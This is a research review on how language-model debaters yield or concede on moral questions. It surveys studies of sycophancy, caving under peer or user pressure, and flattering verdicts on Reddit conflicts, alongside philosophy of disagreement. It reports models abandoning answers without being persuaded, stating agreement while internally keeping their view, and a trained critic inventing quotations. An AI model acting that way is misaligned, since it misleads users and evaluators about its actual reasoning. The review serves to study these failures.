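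The cleanest evidence on the effect of instructions comes from newer models discussing questions without a known answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. Before each reply, a model received a friendly instruction, a hostile one, or neither. The friendly instruction was to seek common ground and concede when the other side had a point. The hostile one was to test each position and not agree without a substantive reason.

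Both instructions reasonably describe warranted concession. But models strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, and in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Qian assigned the instructions without regard to what the messages said, so a gap that large can't be due to better arguments.

The models rarely changed their positions. Between 92% and 97% of final answers matched the initial ones, partly because many models had agreed from the start. In one exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both rejected the idea that university matters more for boys than for girls, but Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the objection, rewrote that part of its case and kept its answer. This is roughly what a debater should do when an objection refutes one of its reasons but not its conclusion.

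When a GPT-5.6 model fully conceded, however, strongly agreeing with a message that had pushed back against it, it changed its answer every time, although there were only about 35 such replies. In groups that mixed models from different developers, the rate of changed answers after full concessions was 55%.

Seeing its own earlier words may also make a model less likely to change its answer. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it chose an average probability of 46% before stating its answer and 93% afterwards. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports a similar effect under peer pressure. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a unanimous group 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer, and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it. An adversarial debater can see several of its own speeches, all arguing for one side.

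*Silent Dissent* also found that in three of four models, agents that gave in still represented their original premise internally, so they may have changed what they said without being persuaded.

AI debaters don't always keep to the opposing roles they are assigned. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had models with opposing personas debate the drafting of a constitution, and two of the six model families failed to keep up the adversarial persona at all. Debaters may also defer to the judge's views. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues described to models a judge who was likely to disagree with them, then let the models choose a side on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The models tended to choose the judge's side over the one they had favoured before.

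None of these experiments tested the same models in both set-ups on the same questions, so the effect of the role itself remains uncertain. The cooperative studies also mostly used small or older models.

### What this means for rewarding concessions

Rewarding concession addresses a problem in adversarial debate, where debaters overestimate their chances of winning and the rules often forbid them to concede. In cooperative debate, models already give up correct answers in deference to other models without a reward, so adding one would make that problem worse.

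Overconfidence also makes it hard to set the size of the bonus. Suppose a debater earns 1 for winning, 0 for losing and 0.6 for conceding. If its chance of winning is 50%, it should concede, but if it believes that chance is 83%, it will keep arguing. A bonus above 0.83 would persuade the overconfident debater to concede, but it would also persuade a well-calibrated debater to concede positions it could defend successfully four times out of five. This matters most if the bonus is only described in the prompt. Training bases rewards on the judge's actual verdicts, so it could correct a debater's overconfidence if those verdicts were sound.

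Rewarding concessions in adversarial debate also means lifting the ban on making them, which brings the debate closer to the cooperative kind. Qian's results suggest that inviting debaters to concede can produce a lot of agreement even without a reward. A developer could therefore lift the ban first, without adding a bonus, and count how often debaters concede to sound objections and to empty ones. If they already concede to empty ones, a bonus would reward the wrong behaviour.

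## When is a concession on a moral question warranted?

The question about the promise to the dying friend has no answer key, so a judge can only assess whether the debater had good reason to change its view, given what it already believed and what it had just heard. Some philosophers would compare the change with the debater's other commitments or with the probabilities it assigns. Others ask how much weight the debater should give to disagreement alone.

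### Taking back a commitment

*Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, sets out rules for taking back statements during an argument. As Krabbe summarises them, people who assert something must defend it when challenged or give it up, and people caught in a contradiction must give up one of the conflicting statements. In one of Krabbe's examples, a speaker claims never to answer questions, agrees that this was an answer, and weakens the claim to "Well, sometimes."

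Giving up a reason affects whatever depends on it. Suppose Peter predicts good skating weather because John says the almanac forecasts it. If Peter admits that the almanac is unreliable, it no longer matters what John said, and Peter has to drop the whole argument. He can still keep the prediction if he has another reason for it, such as a weather report. People who accept every premise of an opponent's argument must accept its conclusion or take back a premise. Under these rules, people retract as much as the objection justifies and no more, as they should in a warranted concession.

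However, these rules don't rule out capitulation. Krabbe allows an exchange in which Peter says the skating weather will last, Olga asks why, and Peter replies "Well, maybe not." Peter doesn't have to explain the change of mind. The only deterrent is that Peter loses the dialogue by giving up the main claim, and a reward for conceding would weaken it. A debate that used these rules would also need to require a reason for each retraction.

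The rules also don't settle which of two conflicting statements to give up. John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), offers some guidance. People start with their judgments about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they repeat this until their principles and judgments agree. Rawls also wanted them to consider rival theories and the arguments for them, rather than only make their initial opinions consistent.

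Rawls would set aside judgments that people make when they are upset or stand to gain from the answer. A debater that earns a bonus for conceding stands to gain, so there is reason to distrust its concessions. A common objection to Rawls's method is that people who start with cruel judgments may end up with a consistent but cruel theory. Considering rival theories makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

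### Checking a debater against its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a numerical test of consistency. They ask a model how probable a claim is, and how probable it is given some new evidence. They also ask how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true, and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should have reached by its own estimates. For a claim *X* and evidence *E*, it is

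P(*X* given *E*) = P(*E* if *X*) × P(*X*) / [P(*E* if *X*) × P(*X*) + P(*E* if not *X*) × (1 − P(*X*))].

Suppose the debater is 80% confident that keeping the promise is right. It then learns that the friend often told people to forget their promises once circumstances had changed. The debater thinks there was a 30% chance of learning this if keeping the promise is right, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Its new confidence should be 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 67%. If it drops to 30%, it has overreacted by its own estimates, and if it stays at 78%, it has hardly taken the information into account. We can identify either error without knowing whether keeping the promise is right.

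A debater can pass this test and still reason badly, as the table shows.

| Situation | Confidence before | Chance of hearing this if keeping the promise is right | Chance if it isn't | Implied confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable debater learns of the friend's habit | 80% | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| Dogmatic debater learns of the friend's habit | 99% | 30% | 60% | 98% |
| Gullible debater hears "every serious ethicist disagrees" | 80% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
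| Debater hears the same from an opponent that would say it anyway | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The dogmatic debater barely changes its view because it was almost certain to begin with. The gullible one abandons its view after an unsupported assertion. Its arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that people rarely say such things unless they are true. Atwell and colleagues intend the test to measure coherence, not moral correctness, so it needs a separate check on whether the model's starting point and its assessment of the evidence are reasonable.

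They applied the test to predicting how conversations would end, judging what is acceptable in different cultures, and judging whether actions in short stories were moral. For the stories, GPT-5.1 wrote extra circumstances that would make an action seem more or less moral. Even with no outside opinion in the prompt, the six models with reported errors typically gave probabilities 20 to 45 percentage points away from their own implied probabilities when asked directly. With errors that large, the test can reveal a pattern over many answers but provides little evidence about a single concession.

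Atwell and colleagues also added an opinion to the prompt, attributed either to a named third party or to the user. Comparing the two isolates the effect of attributing the opinion to the user. Averaged over the three tasks, a third party's opinion had an effect on GPT-4o-mini equivalent to moving from 50% to 58%, and the user's opinion had an effect equivalent to moving from 50% to 60%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the equivalent figures were 48% for a third party's opinion and 63% for the user's.

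In a debate, though, the opponent is more like the third party than the user. A test that measured only special treatment of the user would miss a debater that yielded to everyone. Training can produce such a debater. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its most consistent answers. Before training, a third party's opinion had almost no effect on the model, while the user's had an effect equivalent to moving from 50% to 76%. After training, the equivalent move was from 50% to 66% for a third party and to 68% for the user. The gap narrowed largely because third parties now swayed the model more.

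The error measure can also improve when a debater gives in to pressure. Atwell and colleagues measure error by comparing the model's answer after it hears an opinion with the probability implied by the other evidence alone. Suppose the debater should have dropped to 67% on learning of the friend's habit, but stayed at 78%. If the opponent's insistence then pushes it down to 70%, its error shrinks from 11 points to 3, even though it moved for a bad reason. Atwell and colleagues call this a compensatory distortion, and they found it in most of the models that had reacted too little to the evidence.

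### Is disagreement itself evidence?

The table's last two rows depend on how informative an opponent's opinion is. Philosophers have mostly studied this for epistemic peers, whom Kelly (2006) defines in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. On conciliatory views, a peer's disagreement is evidence that you have made a mistake. On steadfast views, you can reasonably keep your belief if you have weighed the original reasons properly.

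Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a conciliatory view with the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One works out that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is unusually tired or has had more to drink than the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. The first friend can't argue that the other must be wrong because the answer is $43, since that assumes what they disagree about.

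Any reason for blaming the other person must be independent of the disputed reasoning. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first would have such a reason, because checking an answer against the total is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend evidently hadn't done it.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) proposes a more general rule. Under this rule, you estimate, without using your reasoning about the question, how likely you would be to be right if you and another person disagreed in these circumstances. If you do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. With a peer, it is 50%.

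Elga supports the rule by imagining that you and an equally good judge watch a long series of horse races. If you stayed 70% confident in your own judgment whenever you disagreed about the winner, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of 100 disagreements. You would then conclude that you were the better judge without having checked any results, which Elga considers absurd.

Kelly first argued that a peer's disagreement doesn't by itself undermine a belief you have carefully examined. If you have weighed the evidence correctly and your peer hasn't, the two of you aren't in the same position, even if you both feel equally sure. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly later accepted that the disagreement should usually carry some weight. In Kelly's example, a mathematician finds a valid proof, but every colleague who checks it declares it unsound. The mathematician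 should become less confident, even though the colleagues are wrong.

Kelly still denies that peers' opinions alone determine how confident you should be. Suppose the evidence really does support 90% confidence in a claim, and you are 90% confident but a peer is only 10% confident. Giving both opinions equal weight puts you at 50%, whatever the evidence was. Kelly would put you somewhere between 50% and 90%, because the evidence still counts. As more peers reach their views independently, their opinions count for more, and the original evidence can eventually have almost no weight in comparison.

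The dispute remains open. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that moderate versions of the two positions converge. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the response to the conciliatory view as largely negative.

One worry about conciliatory views is that they would leave people with no moral convictions, because intelligent people disagree about almost every serious moral question. Elga replies that people rarely regard their moral opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and how much rights matter. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own view on abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is.

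This reply protects people's convictions, but a debater could also use it to dismiss anyone with a different moral outlook, including the people most likely to notice what the debater had missed. So even if the reply justifies giving little weight to an opponent's opinion, it is a poor reason to ignore their arguments.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

People routinely trust a doctor's word about a drug, but many philosophers find it troubling to trust someone's word about right and wrong, even when it is correct. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes someone who wonders whether eating meat is permissible, asks a friend, and simply trusts the answer. *A plea for moral deference* quotes philosophers who have called this kind of reliance "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

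Critics of moral deference disagree about what is wrong with it. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Robert Hopkins thinks that testimony can provide moral knowledge, but that some other norm makes relying on it illegitimate. Alison Hills argues that people should aim to understand why a moral claim is true, and that they can't gain that understanding by taking someone else's word. On her account, someone who understands why lying is wrong can explain it in their own words and work out what follows in similar cases, while someone who merely takes a pastor's word that lying is wrong may be unable to do either.

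Some philosophers also defend moral deference. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, describes a case from David Enoch, whose emotions easily sway his judgment about military action. A colleague judges such questions more carefully, and Enoch has often come to agree with him later, so he has good reason to think the colleague is more reliable. Even Hills accepts that trusting others can be better when a person can't gain the understanding themselves.

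Hills also argues that people shouldn't revise a moral belief just because somebody disagrees, since the disagreement doesn't explain why the belief would be false. Fritz thinks this goes too far, and distinguishes between becoming less confident, suspending judgment, and adopting the other person's view. Only the last means holding a moral belief on someone else's word.

Fritz imagines two people who form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. Ephraim ignores what others think, while Wanda becomes slightly less confident when she learns that most people who have studied a question for longer disagree with her. She can still explain her beliefs and act on them for the right reasons, so her humility doesn't reduce her understanding. Fritz also defends suspending judgment in response to such disagreement, because it can help people avoid false beliefs while they keep thinking.

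Hills's account suggests asking a debater that has just conceded to explain why the objection succeeds, then to apply the point to a different promise. If it can't, it probably accepted the objection on the opponent's word. Success would be weaker evidence of understanding, because a language model can often fluently justify a view it adopted for no good reason.

### Three objections to keeping the promise

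Suppose the debater has defended keeping the promise to the dying friend by claiming that good consequences never justify breaking a promise. Its opponent then gets it to admit that people may break promises to save a life. These claims contradict each other, so all these approaches require a revision. If the debater gives the first claim a probability of 90% and the second 95%, they total 185%, but the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true can total at most 100%. Bayes' rule can't fix this, because it assumes that the starting probabilities are coherent. The debater can check the contradiction for itself, so it doesn't matter whether the opponent is a peer.

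The approaches may differ on which claim the debater must give up. Krabbe suggests a possible rule that speakers can't retract a deeply held commitment in the same dialogue once an opponent has brought it to light. The debater would then have to keep its judgment about saving a life and drop "never" from its principle about promises. Reflective equilibrium allows it to give up either claim. Most people are surer that a life outweighs a promise than they are of any principle about promises, so they would drop "never" too. A debater that insisted on keeping promises even when someone would die would be consistent, and only its other judgments could count against it.

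A debater who gives up the claim that one should never break a promise isn't committed to breaking the promise in question. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, the opponent can force a further retraction only with an argument whose premises the debater accepts. The argument "You would break a promise to save a life, so you should break one whenever that does more good" needs the extra premise that every gain in good consequences counts in the same way, which the debater can reject.

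A second opponent says that the friend has a habit of releasing people from promises. This new consideration could explain why breaking the promise would be permissible, so even Hills would want the debater to respond to it. The debater should first check whether the claim is true, since the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to invent quotations. If it is true, the debater should admit that this promise may be less binding than it had assumed. It needn't change its view of promises to friends who would have held it to its word.

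It is harder to say how far the debater's confidence should fall. The drop to 67% depended on estimates that another careful debater might not share. Kelly is inclined to think that two people can reasonably have somewhat different levels of confidence on the same evidence, and that neither has to change their confidence when they learn they differ. Christensen is doubtful, and imagines two doctors who weigh the same evidence differently, so that one is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment and the other is 35% confident. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't order that treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the other opinion equally well. In ethics, where people weigh promises against welfare differently, a judge would do better to accept a range of responses than to demand an exact number.

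A third opponent says only, "You're wrong, and every serious ethicist disagrees." If the rules assigned this opponent its side, it would have disagreed whether or not the debater was right. Under Elga's rule, the debater should ask how likely it is to be right given that such an opponent disagrees, and the answer is still 80%. Conciliatory and steadfast philosophers can therefore agree that the debater should keep that confidence and concede nothing.

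Disagreement can be more informative if the opponent was free to agree. Another copy of the same model that reached the opposite conclusion on its own would be close to a peer. Elga would have the debater give that copy's opinion the same weight as its own, while Kelly would also count the original reasons. However, agreement among ten copies would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent thinkers, because the copies had the same training and may make the same mistakes.

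The approaches differ most if the claim about ethicists is backed up, for example by a good survey showing that most of them would break the promise. Elga would want the debater to become much less confident if it regarded those ethicists as peers. Kelly would too if enough of them had reached their views independently. Hills would still want the debater to look for the ethicists' reasons, and Fritz would let it lower its confidence or suspend judgment in the meantime.

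A debater can lower its confidence in response to a survey of ethicists without conceding any objection, since the survey doesn't show which objection persuaded them. It can honestly say that its confidence has dropped from 80% to 60% and that it hasn't heard a good argument against its position. If it instead says "you're right, break the promise", it has adopted a moral view on other people's word. A judge should therefore treat "I'm less sure" and "your objection succeeds" as different statements.

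### Does it matter whether there are moral facts?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this, and some regard moral judgments as expressions of attitude. The main works on disagreement often leave the issue aside. Kelly (2006) notes that some philosophers take persistent moral disagreement as a sign that there is no fact to agree on, then turns to cases where there clearly is one. Some philosophers see people's unease about relying on moral testimony as support for anti-realism. They argue that if there were hidden moral facts, people should be as willing to defer to moral experts as to scientists.

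Realists and anti-realists can mostly judge the contradiction and the friend's habit by the same standard. Anti-realists, too, can want a person's commitments to be consistent, and what the friend would have wanted matters to anyone who cares about the friend. Realists can't inspect the moral facts directly, so they have to rely on the same signs of good reasoning.

Realists and anti-realists have more reason to differ over what a peer's disagreement shows. For a realist, it suggests that one of the two debaters is wrong, just as different readings from two thermometers suggest that one is faulty. For an anti-realist, it may show only that the debater has misunderstood a fact or misapplied its own values. If two debaters agree on the facts and reason equally well but care about different things, some anti-realists would see no reason for either to move. A realist could think that one of them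 is mistaken and still agree that neither has heard an objection that warrants a concession.

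## Do models yield differently on moral questions?

Most measurements of caving use factual questions. Models might yield more on moral questions because they have no fact to cite against an objection, or less because nobody can prove them wrong. The largest study to compare the two found that models respond to pressure less selectively on moral questions, but that result may come from the labels the study used.

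In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark with labelled answers about everyday conduct, duty, justice and character. They recorded each model's first answer, then asked the question again in a fresh prompt that opened with a note recommending one of the options. The strongest notes said that leading experts endorsed the option or that nearly everyone had chosen it. No note gave a reason. The prompts with notes produced 972,000 responses.

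On factual questions, strong notes made models abandon 31.8% of their right answers and correct 40.2% of their wrong ones. On moral questions, models abandoned 37.1% and corrected 36.8%. Kim and Flanigan divided each model's correction rate by its rate of abandoning right answers. The average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. They conclude that models can distinguish helpful from misleading pressure on factual questions but follow both equally on moral ones.

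### Near-chance accuracy

The models' first answers matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. If the labels were unrelated to the models' answers, the ratio would be near 1 regardless of how the models behaved.

When a question has two options, a misleading note about a right answer and a helpful note about a wrong one both recommend the option that the model rejected, and only the researchers know which note is which. If answers were labeled right or wrong at random, the model would switch on about the same share of its "right" answers as of its "wrong" ones, so the ratio of the two shares would be about 1. For example, if a model switched on 740 of 2,000 questions and a coin toss decided each label, about 370 switches would count as caving and 370 as corrections.

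Individual models' results fit this explanation fairly well. The table's last two columns combine the published rates into the share of all answers, right or wrong, that each model gave up when a strong note recommended the other option.

| Model | Facts: right at first | Facts: ratio | Moral: matched label at first | Moral: ratio | Facts: gave up answer | Moral: gave up answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
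| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 1.17 | 9% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 1.12 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 0.92 | 37% | 65% |
| Mistral-24B | 74.3% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 1.01 | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 1.12 | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 1.03 | 27% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 0.96 | 52% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 0.92 | 42% | 65% |
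| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 1.11 | 69% | 12% |

A ratio near 1 doesn't show that questions lack right answers, because the two models that did little better than chance on facts also had factual ratios near 1. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the ratios, since both Qwen models knew most of the facts and still had ratios below 1. A few high scores also pull up the factual average, and its difference from the moral average is barely statistically significant.

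Kim and Flanigan read the near-chance accuracy as a sign that moral questions give models less to check pressure against, but they don't test whether the labels are simply unrelated to the models' answers. Their closest check keeps only questions on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer, about 1,350 of the 2,000 moral ones. The moral ratio for these questions was 0.94. Despite the agreement among models, their answers matched the labels only 51% of the time, compared with 78% for the equivalent factual questions.

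Perhaps the models share moral views that differ from the benchmark's labels, or many of them favoured whichever option came first. The researchers may also have mixed up the labels when they converted the questions to two options. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% is odd for a test that includes commonsense morality. Shuffling the labels at random and recalculating the ratio would show whether the real labels added any information.

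The last two columns don't have this problem because they don't use the labels. On average, models gave up slightly more of their moral answers (37%) than their factual ones (34%). Six models yielded clearly more on moral questions, one showed almost no difference, and two of the smaller Llama models yielded less.

Better evidence that models yield differently on moral questions comes from answers they gave with more than 90% confidence. When those answers matched the label, misleading notes overturned 41.2% of the moral ones and 19.3% of the factual ones. Among answers given with less than 50% confidence, though, the factual ones were far easier to overturn. The comparison covers seven of the models, and Kim and Flanigan call it exploratory.

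Asking GPT-4o for a sentence or two of reasoning raised its cave rate on moral questions from 13.1% to 34.1%, even though the prompt told it to ignore irrelevant social noise. Its correction rate rose by a similar amount. When it could reason at length, notes citing experts led it to give up 56% of the answers that had matched the label, compared with 10% without reasoning. By contrast, Lee found that longer replies from small models on factual questions produced many more corrections and only a little more caving.

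In its written reasoning, the model often turned the note into an argument. In one case, after a note about what most people thought, it reasoned that staying up late to help a boss is common at work and therefore acceptable. In an ethics debate, a judge who read that might think the debater had been persuaded by a reason, when it had only been told that other people disagreed.

These models are also old. GPT-4o, the strongest, dates from 2024 and was already among the least likely to give up an answer.

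### Which views move a model

Wang and Koch (2026) did not use labels in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. For most models, they could read the probability of each rating directly, which shows small shifts that a two-option question would miss.

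In the first experiment, a model received a reminder of its original rating and an argument for a rating on the other side of the scale. When the argument was for a rating two steps away, Sonnet 4.5 became 39 percentage points more likely to give that rating. The increase was 11 points at three steps and almost zero at four or more. For GPT-5.4, the increases were 47 points at two steps, 17 at three and 5 at four.

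Distant views still moved the models. When the argument recommended a rating four steps away, the probability of Sonnet 4.5's original rating fell by about 35 percentage points, and its average rating moved part of the way toward the recommended one. Wang and Koch measure this movement as a share of the distance between the original and recommended ratings. Qwen-3.7-Max covered 50% of the distance when the two ratings were close and 21% when they were at least four steps apart. Half of two steps and a fifth of five steps are both one step, so the model moved roughly as far in both cases. "Resisted" here therefore means that the model did not adopt the distant view.

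The exceptions were DeepSeek-V3.2, which covered a larger share of the distance when the view was further away, and Qwen-2.5, for which distance made almost no difference. Weak arguments for extreme positions don't seem to explain the general pattern, since it held when Wang and Koch adjusted for another model's ratings of how persuasive and clear each argument was.

In the second experiment, the researchers told models that a rating they hadn't favoured was their own earlier answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted rating to its original one in 91% of cases when the planted rating was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. Newer models were much less susceptible, and for GPT-5.4 the figures were 13%, 11% and 8%. No model gave a rating more weight when it was attributed to the user than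 when it was attributed to the model itself, which is hard to explain by sycophancy alone.

Wording mattered more for the newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted rating 85% of the time when told to "consider" that position, but only 7% of the time when told that some people found it reasonable. It may simply have treated the first wording as an instruction to agree, so developers should be careful about telling debaters to consider the other side.

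The third experiment put a model in a group with three copies of itself, each arguing for an assigned rating. When two copies disagreed with the model and one agreed, the five more capable models of the seven tested became more confident in their original rating on average. When all three copies disagreed, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max became less confident, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini still became more confident. The two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, steadily lost confidence as more of the copies disagreed.

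Wang and Koch compare this to people's tendency to conform to a unanimous majority. But each copy also gave an argument, so a model facing three opponents read three arguments against its view and none for it. Some loss of confidence could be reasonable, although three copies of one model aren't independent sources.

The models adopted nearby views more readily than distant ones, and having one ally helped them hold out against two opponents, which counts against the claim that models yield to any objection. But they didn't always yield for good reasons. A view isn't right because it is close to the model's own, or because someone falsely claims the model used to hold it. A debater with these habits would concede small points readily and resist large ones, even when the large objection was sound. An opponent might exploit this by asking for a big concession in several small steps, though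 Wang and Koch didn't test that.

They also suggest, from a comparison with 17 factual questions, that the effect of distance is specific to moral judgment. GPT-4o wrote arguments for wrong ratings at each distance from the correct one, and four models read them. Three showed no clear effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't change its ratings at all.

The comparison with factual questions is weak evidence that distance matters only in ethics. Wang and Koch kept only factual questions that all four models answered correctly with at least 70% confidence, so the models already knew the answers. If a model hardly moves at any distance, the test can't show whether distance matters. The scale also means something different for facts, where a middle rating expresses doubt rather than a moderate position. The result does suggest that these models stick to well-known facts when they read a false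 argument. Testing whether distance matters only in ethics would require factual questions that allow reasonable disagreement, such as estimates from incomplete evidence.

### One conflict, told from both sides

Another way to test a model without an answer key is to describe the same conflict to it twice, once from each side. ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, does this with posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether they were in the wrong. It takes posts where readers cleared the poster and pairs each with a version told by the other party. The model judges whether each narrator was at fault. If it clears both, the pair counts as moral sycophancy.

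In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. One model found neither the teenager nor the mother at fault.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 pairs on four models in spring 2026. They compared the developer interface (API) with the public chatbots.

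| Model | Cleared both narrators, API | Cleared both narrators, public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The rate roughly doubled in the public chatbots for three of the models and roughly halved for DeepSeek. Klem and Peters can't say which feature of the chatbots was responsible, though companies often add instructions that make their chatbots warmer. The API figures are probably a better guide to how a debater would behave, because a developer would normally run one without those additions.

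ELEPHANT's measure doesn't depend on who was right, but it assumes that one of the two was wrong. The forum has a verdict for conflicts in which nobody is at fault. ELEPHANT doesn't offer it, so a model that thinks the teenager's anger was understandable and the mother's evening out was fine has to clear both, and is counted as sycophantic. Such cases are less common because ELEPHANT uses posts whose authors the readers had cleared, and clearing the author usually means blaming the other party.

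A model that is merely lenient will also score badly. If it clears 90% of narrators regardless of which side they are on, it will clear both in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, close to DeepSeek's 82.3%. The score alone doesn't show whether a model is reluctant to blame anyone or tends to side with the narrator. A model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, let four models answer that nobody was at fault. They made small changes to 2,939 posts from the same forum and had the models judge each version. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about how often verdicts changed when the models were simply asked twice. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%. The models then blamed everyone or no one more often, and blamed only the narrator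 or only the other party less often.

Adding the confident statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. In one post, the narrator had questioned their girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. When that statement replaced the closing question, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

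The format of the question had a larger effect than any of these edits. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2% when they could reply freely, often because they gave no verdict. ELEPHANT's forced choice may therefore understate how gently models treat narrators in ordinary conversation. It also doesn't measure whether models yield to objections, since nobody in an ELEPHANT conversation challenges the model's answer.

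### Changes of mind about pictures and everyday dilemmas

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, use the term differently, to mean reversing a moral verdict after a user disagrees. They showed 13 models pictures from two collections, Moralise and MM-MoralBench, and asked whether the behaviour in each was morally wrong. The user then disputed the answer without offering new evidence, and the model judged the same picture again.

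Open models reversed 34% of their verdicts on Moralise and 43% on MM-MoralBench, compared with 7% and 16% for proprietary models. GPT-4o reversed 2.5% and 8.7%. These rates include every reversal, including changes to match the benchmark's label. On MM-MoralBench, 1,495 of the 2,571 changes between right and wrong answers (58%) were corrections, compared with about a third on Moralise.

The user had given no reason, so the corrections still weren't warranted unless a model looked at the picture again and noticed something it had missed. Rabby and colleagues asked for a one-line justification with each new answer but didn't use it to calculate their sycophancy rate, so they would count that model as sycophantic too.

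Some of the reversals look more like a bias toward "morally wrong" than agreement with the user. Qwen2-VL-2B called almost every picture morally wrong the second time, reversing its verdict when the user disputed "not morally wrong" but never when the user disputed "morally wrong". A model that was simply agreeing with the user would have reversed both. InternVL3.5-38B, which had the highest rate on Moralise, showed a similar bias, reversing about 82% of its "not morally wrong" verdicts and 10% of the others.

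Rabby and colleagues also tried 100 ordinary photographs with no obvious moral content, and the four models they tested reversed at most 6% of their verdicts. They take this to mean that moral content makes models more sycophantic. But ordinary photographs are presumably easy to judge, so the difference could come from how hard the questions are, as it could in Wang and Koch's factual comparison.

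One of their remedies discards the conversation and has the model judge the picture five more times without the user's objection. It cut InternVL3.5-38B's reversals on Moralise from 65.6% to 7.0%. But it would discard good objections along with bad ones, like the consistency training that Irpan and colleagues used.

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did give each other reasons. They discussed r/AmItheAsshole posts in pairs for up to four rounds, giving a verdict and an explanation each time. The study used the 1,000 posts that had divided readers most, out of about 3,300. The models were told to prioritize the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement.

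When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66% of posts. Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% of all posts, or about 83% of the posts on which they had disagreed. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 3.1% of all posts, or about 9% of those disagreements. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict six times in 1,000 posts.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen call these changes revisions. They don't treat them all as sycophancy or judge whether the explanations justified the changes. One discussion was about a woman who was annoyed that her partner had accepted thanks for a dinner paid for from their joint account. Claude first sided with her, but after receiving GPT-4.1's explanation, it concluded that the couple had misunderstood each other and neither was at fault. That could be a warranted concession, because the explanation offered another way to read the same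 facts.

Models that reached agreement also came to cite more of the same values, such as personal autonomy. The overlap rose by 30–60% in their discussions, compared with 6–17% in those that ended without agreement. This is consistent with real persuasion, but a model that had given in could just as easily use its opponent's language to explain its new verdict.

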